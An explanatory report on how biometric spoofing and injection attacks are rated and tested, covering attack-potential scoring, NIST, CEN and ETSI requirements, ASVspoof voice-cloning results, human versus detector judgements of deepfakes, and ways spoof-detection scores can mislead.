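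CEN's *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2024), a specification from the European Committee for Standardization, shows what goes into such a rating. It has seven factors:

- time
- expertise
- knowledge of the product
- equipment
- access to the product
- access to the victim's biometric characteristics
- the degree of scrutiny

A success rate can then be tied to a level of attack potential. ISO/IEC's version of IAPAR "at the given attack potential" is the rate for the most successful species that an attacker at that level could use. Suppose a laboratory tests three species:

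| Species | Attack potential required | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|
| A | Basic | 1% |
| B | Moderate | 6% |
| C | High | 40% |

The system's IAPAR is 1% against a basic attacker, 6% against a moderate one and 40% against a highly capable one. The highly capable attacker could also use A or B, but would do best with C. If a vendor advertises 6%, that figure is accurate for moderate attackers, but a buyer who expects attacks from a well-funded criminal group needs the 40% figure.

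Suppose somebody releases a cheap tool that lets a moderate attacker make species C. The system hasn't changed and still accepts 40% of those spoofs, but its IAPAR against a moderate attacker rises from 6% to 40%. An AI model can provide uplift in the same way, by reducing the expertise or time that the best fakes require without making them any better.

Testing laboratories expect such changes. In Biometric Update's *iBeta launches Injection Attack Detection testing against CENS/TS 18099* (2026), a sponsored post about the laboratory iBeta, its assistant director David Yambay explains that attacks are weighted by factors such as time and expertise. He believes the middle level of testing covers attacks with a total weight of up to 39, and the top level those up to 49. An attack weighted 45 would therefore be covered only at the top level. If advancing technology reduced its weight to 38,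 it would fall within the middle level too, and an old certificate for that level would no longer cover every attack it was meant to.

The rating should cover the whole attack. FIDO Alliance's *FIDO L1+ Application of Attack Potential* (2021), which deals with software products, rates only complete attacks and counts every step. Rating the whole attack would make a large difference in Vahl's test of her banks. Cloning her voice might rate as fairly easy for someone with the right tools, but the rating would also have to include stealing her unlocked phone.

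### What a limit on attempts does

Cox's repeated calls to Lloyds showed that a success rate per attempt can understate an attacker's chances. ISO/IEC allow an "attack presentation" to be either a single attempt or a transaction of several attempts. If each spoof attempt has an independent 5% chance of being accepted and the system allows three attempts per transaction, the attacker succeeds in about 14% of transactions. A laboratory could correctly report either figure, so the reader needs to know whether it counted attempts or transactions.

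Temoshok and colleagues allow at most five consecutive failed attempts at biometric login, or ten if the system has spoof detection that meets their requirements. After that, the system must wait at least 30 seconds before each new attempt. After 50 consecutive failures, or 100 with spoof detection, it must turn off biometric login. Agencies may set lower limits.

The effect of the cap depends on who is trying. The table shows the chance of at least one success if every attempt is independent:

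| Attempts | Zero-effort impostor, 0.01% per attempt | Deliberate attacker, 7% per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 7% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 52% |
| 100 | 1% | 99.9% |

A cap of 100 attempts keeps the stranger's chance at about 1%, but it hardly protects against a deliberate attacker with a 7% success rate per attempt. The figures in the right-hand column are probably too high, because they assume that attempts are independent, which is unlikely when the attacker reuses the same spoof. If 7% of spoofs always work and the rest never do, an attacker with one spoof has a 7% chance however often they try. Both cases have the same per-attempt rate, so a laboratory would have to record how each spoof did over repeated attempts to tell them apart.

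NIST also allows biometrics only together with a physical device that the user possesses, so the attacker in the table has already stolen that device. The delays mean that using all 100 attempts takes at least 45 minutes.

A limit on attempts per account protects less against an attacker who will accept any account. With a 7% success rate, one attempt on each of 1,000 accounts would yield about 70 successes without reaching the limit on any of them. Trying this with stolen devices would be slow, but it is a more serious concern when a central service checks everyone's biometrics over the internet. Temoshok and colleagues recommend comparing biometrics on the user's own device, partly because central services are open to larger-scale attacks.

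### Attacks that bypass the sensor

A much larger restriction on all the scores discussed so far is that ISO/IEC 30107-3 covers only attacks at the sensor. An earlier part of the same series identifies nine points where someone could attack a biometric system, but CEN explains that the series deals with only the first. An injection attack happens at the second point, where the attacker replaces the sample from the sensor before the software analyses it.

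This gap mattered less when the organisation checking people's identities also owned the camera, as at a border gate. Many banks and governments now let people enrol from home, with a phone or computer that the organisation doesn't control. A low IAPAR for masks and screens is only weak evidence that a system will reject injected video, because its spoof detector may rely on traces that a mask or screen leaves in the picture.

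Biometric Update's *EAB previews biometric injection attack detection standardization developments* reports that experts at the European Association for Biometrics regard presentation attacks as mostly manual and small in scale, whereas an attacker who has found a way to inject data can repeat the attack in bulk. It is harder to establish how common injection attacks are. Carta (2025), in *Injection attack*, cites a 783% increase in 2024, but the figure comes from iProov, a company that sells defences, and a percentage increase without a starting number doesn't show how many attacks there were.

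ETSI, the European telecommunications standards institute, treats presentation and injection as separate threats in TS 119 461, its 2025 specification for checking identities remotely. It adds that an attacker using any deepfake has to combine the generated content with one of these two kinds of attack. Whether a realistic video of the victim's face succeeds therefore depends partly on how it reaches the system.

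Some threats remain outside both kinds of test. ETSI lists social engineering, in which the impostor tricks or forces the real person into completing the identity check and then takes control of the resulting credentials. The attack succeeds even though the face is genuine and the biometric system makes no error. The other seven points of attack, such as the stored biometric data and the final decision, fall under general IT security. Even ISO/IEC 19792, the broader standard for evaluating the security of biometric systems, leaves out databases and communication channels (ISO/IEC, 2025).

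### How Europe tests for injection

CEN published its specification, CEN/TS 18099, in November 2024 to fill the gap at the second point. It defines an attack type as a combination of an injection method and a species of fake data, such as all face deepfakes made with the same software. Some defences target the method, looking for signs that the data did not come from a genuine camera, while others target the data, examining its content for signs of forgery. The same deepfake could therefore succeed with one injection method and fail with another, and a rating of how real it looks cannot predict whether a defence that targets the method will stop it.

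Carta, who edited the specification and runs a laboratory that sells such tests, describes the procedure. The laboratory looks for an attack that gets past the system, checks whether it can reproduce the attack, and then rates the attack potential. The three levels, Basic, Substantial and High, differ in the number of attacks and days of testing.

Carta calls the approach "deterministic" because it aims to make sure that the system has no vulnerability, though he adds that no system is invulnerable. This is a different goal from estimating a rate. If an attack works once in 50 tries, its IAPAR is 2%, which would be well within most certification limits. In a search for vulnerabilities, the same attack counts as a weakness if the laboratory can reproduce it with the effort allowed at that level. Searching for vulnerabilities suits injection better, since somebody who finds a reliable method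 can use it many times. But a clean result means only that one laboratory found no vulnerability in the time it had.

CEN/TS 18099 does not cover presentation attacks, so a vendor needs separate tests for presentation and injection attacks. For example, the identity company ShareID obtained certification covering both ISO/IEC spoof-detection standards and the CEN specification (Liang, 2026, *ShareID secures high-level certification across PAD and IAD standards*).

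### What NIST requires

The final NIST guidelines of July 2025 address strangers, spoofs and injection, but are stricter about some than others. NIST uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations.

| Rule for biometric login | Force |
|---|---|
| Match at most 1 in 10,000 zero-effort impostors, in every demographic group | Required |
| Detect spoofs in face recognition | Required |
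| Detect spoofs in fingerprint and iris recognition | Recommended |
| Keep IAPAR below 7% | Recommended |
| Check the integrity of the sensor and the device it belongs to | Recommended |
| Authenticate the sensor or device before capture, if a central service does the comparison | Required |
| Use voice to verify the user | Prohibited |

NIST requires only one attack success rate, the rate for strangers who do not try to deceive the system. Federal agencies must have spoof detection for faces, but NIST only recommends the number that would show whether it works. NIST sets no success rate for injection attacks and instead has rules about whether the data comes from a trustworthy device. Temoshok and colleagues are stricter about voice than the British banks that Vahl tested, since a federal system that follows their guidelines cannot accept a voice as proof of identity, however good its spoof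 detector is.

### Where the standards stand in late 2026

European rules specify the attacker more explicitly. Under TS 119 461, providers must consider attackers with at least moderate attack potential for ETSI's Baseline level of identity proofing, and high potential for its Extended level. An accredited laboratory must test the provider's injection defences at CEN's Substantial level for Baseline and at its High level for Extended. The provider's spoof detection needs a separate evaluation under ISO/IEC 19989-3. The first tests are due by the end of 2026 and must be repeated at least every two years.

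ETSI sets no maximum APCER because, it says, the technology improves too quickly for a fixed number. Each provider instead chooses its own target, which must at least match industry best practice, and updates it as threats change. The drawback is that two providers can both comply while aiming at different error rates. ETSI also requires a limit on retries but doesn't specify the number.

EU law has started to make these rules binding. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/798* (European Commission, 2026) applies an adapted version of ETSI's Extended level to some people who enrol remotely for a European Digital Identity Wallet, an app that holds official identity data. From 19 August 2027, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1566* (European Commission, 2025) will also apply the ETSI specification to companies that issue qualified certificates, which support legally recognised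 electronic signatures. The laboratory deadline is earlier, and *QTSPs face end-2026 deadline for biometric attack testing under eIDAS* (Singal, 2026) reported in October that it still stood.

The injection specification behind these obligations is provisional. CEN approved it for an initial three years, with a consultation after two years, in late 2026, on whether to make it a full European standard. The French and German cybersecurity agencies have found it too vague in places. Biometric Update's *EUDI Wallet onboarding can't wait for biometrics security standards completion* quotes their complaint that the wording of current requirements leaves "room for interpretation" in audits and evaluations, which makes results harder to compare. Two laboratories could therefore certify resistance to the same level of attacker after running tests of different difficulty.

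Specialists in biometrics and cybersecurity are jointly drafting a worldwide equivalent, ISO/IEC 25456, using the European specification as their starting point. Biometric Update reports that it will probably also weight attacks by their complexity. Yambay expects it to be more comprehensive than the European version and to clarify points that version left unclear. Publication is planned for 2027. ISO/IEC have also approved work on a separate standard, *Information technology — Biometric deepfake attack detection*, for testing how well biometric systems detect deepfakes.

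## Do more convincing fakes get through more often?

Realism would be a useful shortcut if the fakes people found most convincing also got past security most often. Testing this requires people and automated systems to judge the same fakes. The organisers of the 2019 ASVspoof challenge, a public contest on detecting fake speech, did this for 13 ways of faking a voice. The technology is now old, but the results show how far human and automated judgements can differ.

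### People and machines judge the same voices

Wang, Yamagishi and colleagues (2019), in *ASV spoof 2019*, describe a database that university and company laboratories spent more than six months building. Some systems turned text into speech, while others converted one person's speech into another person's voice. The test set contains 13 methods, labelled A07 to A19, which all imitated the same 48 people.

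The organisers ran the fakes through a matcher and, separately, through two basic spoof detectors, B1 and B2, which they had given to contestants as a starting point. Both detectors had been trained on fakes from six methods. Two of the 13 test methods used the same algorithms as training methods, and the other 11 were new.

They also recruited 1,145 listeners online and asked them to imagine working in a bank's call centre. In one task, listeners heard a clip and rated from 1 to 10 how sure they were that a human had produced it. In the other, they compared a clip with an earlier recording of the customer and rated whether the two voices belonged to the same person. The instructions warned that rejecting too many callers would bring complaints from real customers, so the listeners faced roughly the same trade-off as the software. Each method received about 1,200 scores.

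Four of the methods show the range of results:

| Attack | How it made the voice | Matcher's equal error rate | Detector B1's equal error rate | Listeners' verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A10 | Neural network that turns text into speech | 57.73% | 15.16% | Fooled: natural, and like the target |
| A13 | Synthetic voice converted into the target's voice | 46.78% | 26.15% | Easily detected as fake |
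| A16 | Short pieces of the target's real speech, joined together | 64.52% | 0.00% | Not discussed individually |
| A17 | Human voice converted into the target's voice | 3.92% | 19.62% | Easily detected as fake |

The matcher's equal error rate was 2.48% for strangers who used their own voices. An equal error rate of 50% means the matcher does no better than chance at telling fakes from customers. Above 50%, it tends to score the fakes as better matches than the customers' own speech.

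These rates do not measure the share of attacks that would succeed. At the threshold that gives 57.73% for A10, the matcher would also reject 57.73% of customers, which no bank would tolerate. A more lenient threshold would accept at least as many of A10's fakes. The detector would then stop some of them, but Wang and colleagues do not report how many fakes passed both the matcher and the detector.

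The attack A10 fits the view that more convincing fakes get through more often. Listeners' similarity ratings showed no significant difference between A10 and the real customers, and their naturalness ratings differed only slightly. The matcher and both detectors also performed poorly against it. If A10 had been the only attack in the study, realism would have seemed to predict an attack's success very well.

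A13 is evidence to the contrary. Listeners easily recognised it as fake, but the matcher did almost as badly on it as on A10, and B1 made more errors on it than on any other attack in the test set. Anyone screening the 13 methods by ear would probably have dismissed A13 as harmless.

A16 reuses pieces of the target's real speech, which preserves much of what makes the voice recognisable, and it fooled the matcher more than any other method. The detector B1 still caught it every time. B1's success is less impressive because its training data included a method that used the same algorithm as A16. However, B2 was trained on the same data and still had an equal error rate of 6.31%.

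The fakes that were hard to detect often differed between B1 and B2. B1 made no errors on A07, while B2's error rate was 12.86%. On A14, B1's error rate was 10.85% and B2's was 1.22%. So even a machine's score for how real a voice sounds depends on which machine is used.

King (2025), in *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection*, a review revised in November 2026, suggests why people and software judge voices differently. Speaker-verification models do not simulate human listening, and researchers have found that they rely entirely on low-level acoustic features. A voice with an odd rhythm can therefore bother a listener but still pass verification if its fine acoustic detail matches. King describes a similar mismatch in a 2020 challenge on disguising voices for privacy, where automatic measures did not correlate with listeners' opinions.

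### Why A17 was not the most dangerous attack

A17 had the highest normalised t-DCF in the 2019 results for B1, at 0.982, compared with 0.673 for A13 and 0.415 for A10. This measure compares the average cost of errors with the cost of a useless detector. Higher values are worse, so a reader could easily conclude that A17 was the most dangerous of the 13 attacks.

The matcher's results contradict this. Its equal error rate on A17 was 3.92%, not much above the 2.48% for strangers who were not trying to imitate anyone. The matcher would have rejected most of A17's fakes even if the detector had missed them all.

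The high figure comes from the division. A normalised cost near 1 means that the detector hardly improves on having no detector. This can happen because an attack evades the detector and does great harm, or because the attack does so little harm that the detector has almost nothing to prevent.

At the imaginary bank from the earlier t-DCF example, 5% of attempts are spoofs, and the matcher rejects 2% of customers and accepts 1% of strangers. Suppose that the detector misses half of all spoofs and rejects 1% of genuine voices, and that the matcher accepts a weak clone 4% of the time and a strong clone 90% of the time.

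| | Weak clone | Strong clone |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss without the detector | 0.040 | 0.470 |
| Average loss with the detector | 0.039 | 0.254 |
| Normalised cost | 0.98 | 0.54 |

The detector makes the same errors against both clones. The strong clone causes more than six times as much loss, but the weak clone has the worse normalised cost, because the benefit of stopping half of its spoofs barely outweighs the cost of turning away 1% of genuine callers.

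Wang and colleagues used an earlier version of the formula, so the example illustrates the reasoning but does not reproduce the 0.982. Kinnunen and colleagues later found that the weight on a missed spoof, which depends on how often the matcher accepts it, varied substantially among the 2019 attacks. A miss by the detector matters least for A17, which has the lowest matcher error rate of the 13 attacks.

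This depends on the system having a matcher. If a service checked only whether callers were human, and not who they were, A17 would be a much bigger problem than A16. The danger also depends on which matcher the service uses. Wang and colleagues suggest that attackers might choose A17 because its method was judged the most capable of spoofing in a 2018 contest, but it was the least capable against the 2019 matcher.

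### When only the quality changes

The 13 methods differ in many ways at once, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of realism. Some of the 2019 comparisons isolate it better because most other factors stayed the same.

A10 and A11 were the same system except for the last step, which turns a description of the sound into audio. A10 used a neural network for this, and A11 used a faster algorithm that needs no training. Listeners detected A11 much more easily. The detector B1 did too, with an equal error rate of 0.08% on A11 and 15.16% on A10. The matcher's equal error rate was similar for both, at 59.64% for A11 and 57.73% for A10. In this pair, A10's more realistic voice was much better at evading the detector but no better at passing for the customer.

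A14 and A15 also differed only in the last step, and listeners again rated them differently. A14 was harder for detector B1 to catch, with an error rate of 10.85% compared with 1.26% for A15. But A15 was harder for B2, at 2.22% compared with 1.22% for A14, so the listeners' ranking can match the results of only one detector.

The strongest evidence that quality helps comes from replay attacks, in which the attacker secretly records a customer and plays the recording to the system. Wang and colleagues simulated these in 27 acoustic environments, varying how close the attacker was to the customer when recording and how good the loudspeaker was. The test set contained 116,640 replays.

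Better copies caused more errors. The matcher's error rate was highest when the attacker recorded from within 50 centimetres and used a hypothetical perfect loudspeaker, and it fell steadily as the distance increased or the loudspeaker got worse. Both detectors' error rates followed the same pattern, though loudspeaker quality affected them considerably more than distance did.

That relationship is clear, but it concerns fidelity to the original sound, which is not quite the same as how genuine something seems to a person. The organisers did not ask anyone to listen to the replays because differences between listeners' headphones would have made the answers hard to interpret. The attacks were also all of one kind. Improving a given method is likely to make it succeed more often, and a rise in realism may be a fair warning of that. Comparing different methods by realism is much riskier. Listeners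 easily detected both A13 and A17, yet the matcher's error rate was 46.78% on one and 3.92% on the other.

### Face videos that people catch and software misses

People and machines also disagree about fake videos. Korshunov and Marcel (2020), in *Deepfake detection*, showed 60 people a selection from 120 short videos, half of them genuine and half with a swapped face. They had sorted the fakes by eye into five groups of 12, from very easy to very difficult to spot. Viewers answered "real", "fake" or "I do not know". After the researchers excluded five people who had not paid attention, each video had about 19 answers.

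The viewers' judgments mostly matched the sorting. They called the most difficult fakes fake only 24.5% of the time, compared with 71.1% for the "easy" ones. They correctly judged 82.2% of the genuine videos to be real.

Korshunov and Marcel then gave the same videos to four detectors, made by training two types of detector on each of two other deepfake collections. All four had been almost perfect on test videos from the collections they were trained on. On the new videos, they all did worst on fakes that people found easy to spot, and some caught fakes that people usually missed. Across all 120 videos, people did better than any of the four.

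With only 12 videos in each group, the exact pattern could easily change with another selection. The detectors were also tested on unfamiliar material, so their odd ranking may reflect their training more than the faces. Anyone using such a detector would face the same problem, though, since attackers also use fakes the detector has not seen. A more serious limitation is that the study had no matcher, so it tested whether software could recognise a fake but not whether anyone could use the fake to log in as somebody else.

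Surveys of the field have often left out the impact of fakes on biometric recognition too. In *Face Deepfakes*, Fernando, Priyasad and colleagues (2025) compared their review with earlier ones and marked most of those as not covering it. Their own review deals separately with measures of a fake's quality and with how well fakes fool face recognition.

They also distinguish face swapping from reenactment, which animates a picture of a person with someone else's movements while keeping the pictured person's identity. A realism score could rank a clumsy reenactment of the customer's own photograph below a smooth face swap, but a face matcher might well score the reenactment higher because the face in it started out as the customer's.

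### Voice clones against a newer matcher

Voice matchers and voice cloning have both improved since 2019. In *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis*, Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained three freely available cloning systems on 20 minutes of speech from each of 50 Mandarin speakers. They set their matcher to accept only one stranger in 10,000.

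The matcher accepted between 43.1% and 82.7% of the clones, depending on the cloning system. The ranking matched the average similarity between the clones and the real speakers:

| Average similarity score | Share of clones the matcher accepted |
|---|---|
| 0.558 | 43.1% |
| 0.598 | 56.2% |
| 0.679 | 82.7% |

This is weak evidence that better fakes get through more often, because matchers use the same kind of similarity score to make their decisions, so clones with higher scores would be expected to get through more often. Hong and colleagues did not ask listeners which clones sounded most real, and even if they had, three cloning systems would be too few to establish a pattern.

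The 82.7% also leaves out the spoof detector, which the researchers tested separately, so it is not an end-to-end success rate. They describe the matchers they evaluated as commercial, but they trained the one behind these figures themselves on a public dataset. The result shows that a strict limit on accepting strangers does little to stop clones, but not how often a clone would get into a customer's account at any particular bank.

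The detector had an equal error rate of 0.83% on fakes from the three cloning systems in its training data, and 24.84% on a small set of 326 clips, about half of them made by eight other speech generators. Hong and colleagues examined the errors by hand and found that many involved high-quality speech with natural rhythm and breathing, so realism may have contributed. But these eight generators also worked differently from the systems in the training data, and the study cannot separate the effect of that difference from the effect of sounding natural.

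A contest that included both speech generators and verification systems could help to separate how convincing a fake is from how often it gets through. The WildSpoof Challenge has a track for each, but Wu and colleagues score the generators on quality and speaker similarity, not on how often their voices deceive the other track's systems. Although each generator team had to submit more than 17,000 clips, the organisers treat the tracks as independent, and no team can enter both.

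Speaker similarity is probably the most informative generator score about an attack, because it closely tracked acceptance by the matcher in Hong and colleagues' test. But it would not have singled out A16 as an attack that a detector could stop every time. Sound quality seems an even poorer guide, since the 2019 listeners would have marked down A13.

### When the safeguard is a person

How real a fake voice sounds affects whether it fools a relative who has to judge the caller by ear. The 2019 listeners made a similar judgement, and A10 would have fooled many of them. But they could replay each clip as often as they liked and were told to ignore what the caller said, conditions very different from those of a live call.

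As in Barrington and colleagues' listening test, the result depends on what listeners are asked. In *I Hear, Therefore I Trust*, Erscoi and Kinnunen (2026) played 20 clips to 47 listeners and asked them to mark any parts that sounded artificial. Five clips were genuine, five were fully synthetic and ten mixed real and synthetic speech. Listeners marked only 8.3% of the fully synthetic speech as fake, yet they rated the fully synthetic clips worst on how mechanical, expressive and clear the voices sounded.

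The synthetic voices were the least convincing of the three kinds by the quality ratings, but the markings suggest that listeners hardly ever caught them. Part of the gap may come from the task, because marking suspicious passages suits a clip with a few fake words better than one that is fake throughout. There were also only five fully synthetic clips. Still, an attacker benefits if listeners sense that a voice is slightly off but do nothing about it, and a quality rating doesn't measure whether they act.

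In *You Can't Spot a Deepfake—And Neither Can Your Brain Nor Eyes*, Arisoy, Huq and colleagues (2026) came closer to the question that matters in an impersonation by asking 24 people whether the person in a clip was a particular named or previously introduced individual. Each participant watched 104 short, silent clips without knowing that the study was about deepfakes. The researchers tracked participants' gaze and obtained usable recordings of brain activity from 20 of them.

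Participants accepted as real 26.68% of the clips that the researchers counted as manipulated, and 31.94% when the face was familiar. Neither brain activity nor gaze differed significantly between real and deepfake clips. The title overstates the results, since people rejected nearly three-quarters of the manipulated clips. With only 20 participants, the brain recordings could also have missed a small effect.

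Participants may have accepted more fakes of familiar people because they were readier to accept any clip of a face they knew, and the quality of the fakes may have had little to do with it. They also accepted 90.39% of genuine clips of familiar people, compared with 71.76% of genuine clips of people they had only just been introduced to.

Arisoy and colleagues define a successful attack as one that deceives the viewer and leaves no distinct trace in brain activity or gaze. But they accept that whether an attack works on an unaided viewer depends only on that person's conscious decision. Their experiment did not include a face recognition system, so it cannot show whether the clips that fooled people would also have fooled software.

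It did include unaltered videos of real people who looked like Tom Cruise, Barack Obama or Donald Trump. Participants accepted these as the celebrity only 7.74% of the time, far less often than they accepted deepfakes. No fake could have been more realistic than this footage, but the person in it was recognisably somebody else.

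## How can a spoofing score mislead?

Biometric testers have found several ways that a correctly calculated score can mislead people about how secure a system is, even when the laboratory measures attack success instead of realism.

### Averages hide the worst attack

The ISO/IEC standard for spoof testing includes an example in which two systems each face ten attack species, and the laboratory presents each species 100 times.

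| | System 1 | System 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofs detected, each of the first nine species | 100 of 100 | 85 of 100 |
| Spoofs detected, tenth species | 0 of 100 | 85 of 100 |
| Overall detection rate | 90% | 85% |
| APCER for the worst species | 100% | 15% |

System 1 has the better average, but anyone who learns about the tenth species can use it to get past the system every time. ISO/IEC therefore consider System 1 worse in a security analysis. System 1 would be the better choice if something else kept attackers from using the tenth species, such as a guard who would notice it.

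The average also depends on which species the laboratory includes. If it added ten easy species that System 1 always detects, the overall rate would rise from 90% to 95%, although the system would be no safer.

Real detectors can be just as uneven. NIST tested 82 face spoof detectors from 45 developers and published the results for each type of attack in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10* (Ngan, Grother and Hom, 2023). The table shows how often one algorithm from the company ID R&D missed impersonation attacks in still images, at a threshold that rejected 1% of genuine images.

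| Attack type | Attack images | Missed by ID R&D's algorithm | Missed by the best algorithm for that type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed photo or screen | 1,417 | 0% | 0% |
| Printed photo or screen, close-up | 1,417 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Flexible silicone mask | 207 | 2% | 0% |
| Undisclosed type 1 | 1,119 | 10% | 7% |
| Undisclosed type 4 | 619 | 42% | 13% |
| Undisclosed type 7 | 4,573 | 42% | 1.2% |

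The algorithm's six rates average about 16%, or about 25% when weighted by the number of images. Neither figure describes the risk from an attacker who knows which type works.

The published remedy is to analyse each attack species separately and report the worst result. ISO/IEC does this in its rates for a given attack potential, and the FIDO Alliance does it by setting a limit for each species.

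### No laboratory can test a representative sample of fakes

The worst species in a test may not be the worst that exists, because there is no complete list of possible spoofs to sample from. For fingerprints alone, ISO/IEC estimate that small differences in materials and manufacture could define tens of thousands of species. A proper statistical test of them would take hundreds of thousands of presentations, and its results would not apply to the next set of new materials. In an ordinary biometric test, by contrast, a laboratory can recruit volunteers who resemble the system's future users, and a different group should give similar error rates.

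Results also depend on the tester. According to ISO/IEC, an APCER above zero proves only that a spoof of that species can succeed. Another tester might get a higher or lower rate, and the same tester might do better after practice, so a second laboratory may fail to reproduce the first one's figure. More attempts by the same tester would not solve this problem, because they would only estimate that tester's success rate more precisely.

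The face recognition company Paravision has had quite different results in tests of its spoof detection. It missed no attacks in a test by the commercial laboratory iBeta, according to Paravision's *Making sense of DHS RIVR PAD in a world of iBeta*. It missed 1.7% of attacks in a recent test by the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS), according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable*, and 3.3% in an earlier DHS test, according to Paravision's *Why DHS RIVTD Matters, and What to Ask Your Liveness Vendor*. The software versions may have differed as well as the attacks, so these figures don't show how much the choice of tester mattered. Still, a buyer who saw only the 0% would have had too favourable a picture.

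ISO/IEC advise considering the tester's experience, knowledge and resources in any comparison. Another solution is to test every product with the same attacks, as NIST and DHS do. This makes a ranking fairer, but only for those attacks.

### What zero successes can prove

A spoof that fails in all 300 laboratory attempts may still work occasionally. If the attempts are independent and the true success rate is 1%, the chance of 300 failures in a row is 0.99<sup>300</sup>, or about 5%, so the result is only just compatible with a 1% rate.

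Under the rule of three, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the success rate is about 3/*n* after *n* independent attempts with no successes. The limit is the rate *p* at which there is a 5% chance that all *n* attempts fail, so (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05. When *p* is small, the solution is close to 3/*n* because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

In NIST's test, the best algorithm for silicone masks missed none of the 207 images, and Ngan and colleagues give its error rate as "0 ± 0". They calculated the margin by drawing repeated samples from the test results, which contained no misses, so every sample had an error rate of zero. By the rule of three, the true rate could be as high as 1.4%.

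More attempts lower the upper limit on the spoofs' success rate, but by less than the total suggests if the attempts are split among several species. Innovatrics' *Level 1 iBeta presentation attack detection conformance* advertises that the company's software detected all 1,500 attempted spoofs in iBeta's tests. If the attempts were independent, the upper limit would be 0.2%. If the laboratory had divided them equally among ten species, each species would have had 150 attempts and a limit of 2%.

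Repeated attempts with the same mask are rarely independent. In an extreme case, a laboratory might make ten masks, each of which either always works or never works, and present each one 150 times. The 1,500 attempts would give only ten independent results. Even if every attempt failed, about a quarter of all such masks could still work. Making more masks would therefore reduce the uncertainty more than presenting the same ones again. ISO/IEC point out that the uncertainty for each species depends on how many different spoofs the laboratory made and how many people it copied.

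### Detectors that learn accidents of the data

A detector trained on examples may learn to separate genuine recordings from fakes by an accidental difference between them, which researchers call shortcut learning. For example, the genuine recordings in a collection might have different pauses from the synthetic ones because of how somebody prepared the files. A detector could then score well by measuring the pauses.

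*An Intervention-Based Framework for Shortcut Diagnosis in Spoofing Countermeasures* (Rubio, Bello and colleagues, 2026) looked for shortcuts by changing one property of the test recordings at a time: the parts without speech, the range of frequencies, or the volume and background noise. Changing the parts without speech leaves the traces of synthesis in the voice intact, so a detector that relies on those traces should do about as well as before.

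One detector, trained on data from the 2019 ASVspoof challenge, did far worse. Its detection cost on unaltered recordings was only 0.004, but changing the silences multiplied that by 45 to 67, while adding noise multiplied it by about six at most. For a second detector, changing the silences multiplied the detection cost by no more than 2.4, but one change to the frequencies multiplied it by 17. The 17-fold increase is harder to interpret, because removing frequencies may also remove real evidence of synthesis.

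Rubio and colleagues also found that the length of the opening silence was almost enough to identify some of the 2019 attacks as fake. A low detector error rate on one of those attacks may therefore partly reflect how its creators handled silence. This is another reason to be cautious about the 2019 challenge's comparison between listeners and detectors.

The organisers of ASVspoof 5, a later round of the challenge, trimmed the silences and evened out the volume in their evaluation data but not in their training data. When Rubio and colleagues added that training data to the 2019 training set, the silences became an even stronger clue. More training data doesn't remove a shortcut if the new recordings contain the same accidental differences.

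NIST's face test suggests a similar problem. The ordinary photo and screen attacks usually showed the edge of the picture and the hands holding it. Every algorithm made more errors on close-ups that showed neither. One from the company Idemia went from missing no attacks to missing 2.8% of them. Some detectors had probably relied on the edges and hands, which are useful evidence of a fake but may not always be visible.

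### Good scores that don't carry over to new data

Even without an obvious shortcut, a detector may fail on fakes or recording conditions that are new to it. *Spoofing-Aware Speaker Verification via Wavelet Prompt Tuning and Multi-Model Ensembles* (Farhadipour, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes a University of Zurich entry in the WildSpoof Challenge. Its spoof detector, trained on the SpoofCeleb collection, had an equal error rate of just 0.16% on other recordings from that collection.

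The organisers then scored the complete system, including the matcher, on several collections. The table gives three teams' a-DCF, the average penalty for the whole system's errors.

| Team | SpoofCeleb | ASVspoof 5 |
|---|---|---|
| T01 | 0.086 | 0.042 |
| T02 | 0.161 | 0.027 |
| University of Zurich | 0.046 | 0.409 |

The Zurich system was the best of the three on SpoofCeleb and by far the worst on ASVspoof 5, where its cost was about nine times as high. Farhadipour and colleagues attribute the gap to unseen attacks and the difficulty of moving between collections. They suggest training on a wider range of recordings and attacks.

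Image detectors have the same weakness. In *Evaluating Deepfake Detectors in the Wild*, Pirogov and Artemev (2025) tested six publicly available detectors on more than 500,000 face swaps they had made with two newer tools. They measured each detector's AUC, the probability that it rates a random fake as more suspicious than a random genuine image. Random guessing would score 50%. Fewer than half of the detectors scored above 60%, and the worst scored 50%, although all had been nearly perfect on older collections.

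Many of the fakes in those older collections came from tools that predate 2019, so the drop is not surprising. Still, it shows that a high score on an old public collection is weak evidence that a detector will catch newer fakes. Pirogov and Artemev work for Sumsub, which sells identity checks, and their results for free detectors don't show how well commercial products would do.

Another drawback of public collections is that developers can train on them. Howard, Plesh and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios*, argue that tests of commercial systems need either new recordings or collections that developers have never had access to. For this reason, NIST kept its test images on its own computers and had developers send in their software.

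### Thresholds chosen after the test

A tester who knows which samples are fake can pick the threshold that gives the best result, as speech researchers do when they publish minimum t-DCF costs. Rubio and colleagues chose their threshold this way, using the unaltered test recordings. This made the starting cost as low as possible, so the later increases looked larger.

NIST used the scores from its test to set each algorithm's threshold so that the algorithm wrongly rejected 1% of the genuine images. This makes the comparison between algorithms fair, but it leaves out the difficulty of finding the right threshold before real customers arrive. The miss rate also depends on the share of genuine images the algorithm is allowed to reject. At the 1% setting, an algorithm from CyberLink missed 13% of the type 4 attacks. To miss only 1% of them, it would have had to reject 21% of genuine images.

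Howard and colleagues tested face spoof detectors from nine companies, which had set their thresholds in advance to reject 1% of genuine users. In September 2024, 634 paid volunteers took selfies on three phone models in up to three conditions.

| Conditions | Average share of genuine users rejected | Median | Systems below 3% on all three phones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office light, staff guidance | 4% | 0% | 7 of 9 |
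| Office-level brightness, automatic capture by an app | 8% | 2% | 4 of 9 |
| Low light, staff guidance | 14% | 4% | 1 of 9 |

A few very poor results pulled up the averages, which is why the medians are much lower. One system rejected no genuine users in office light, but in low light it rejected 4% of them on a Samsung phone and 66% on an iPhone.

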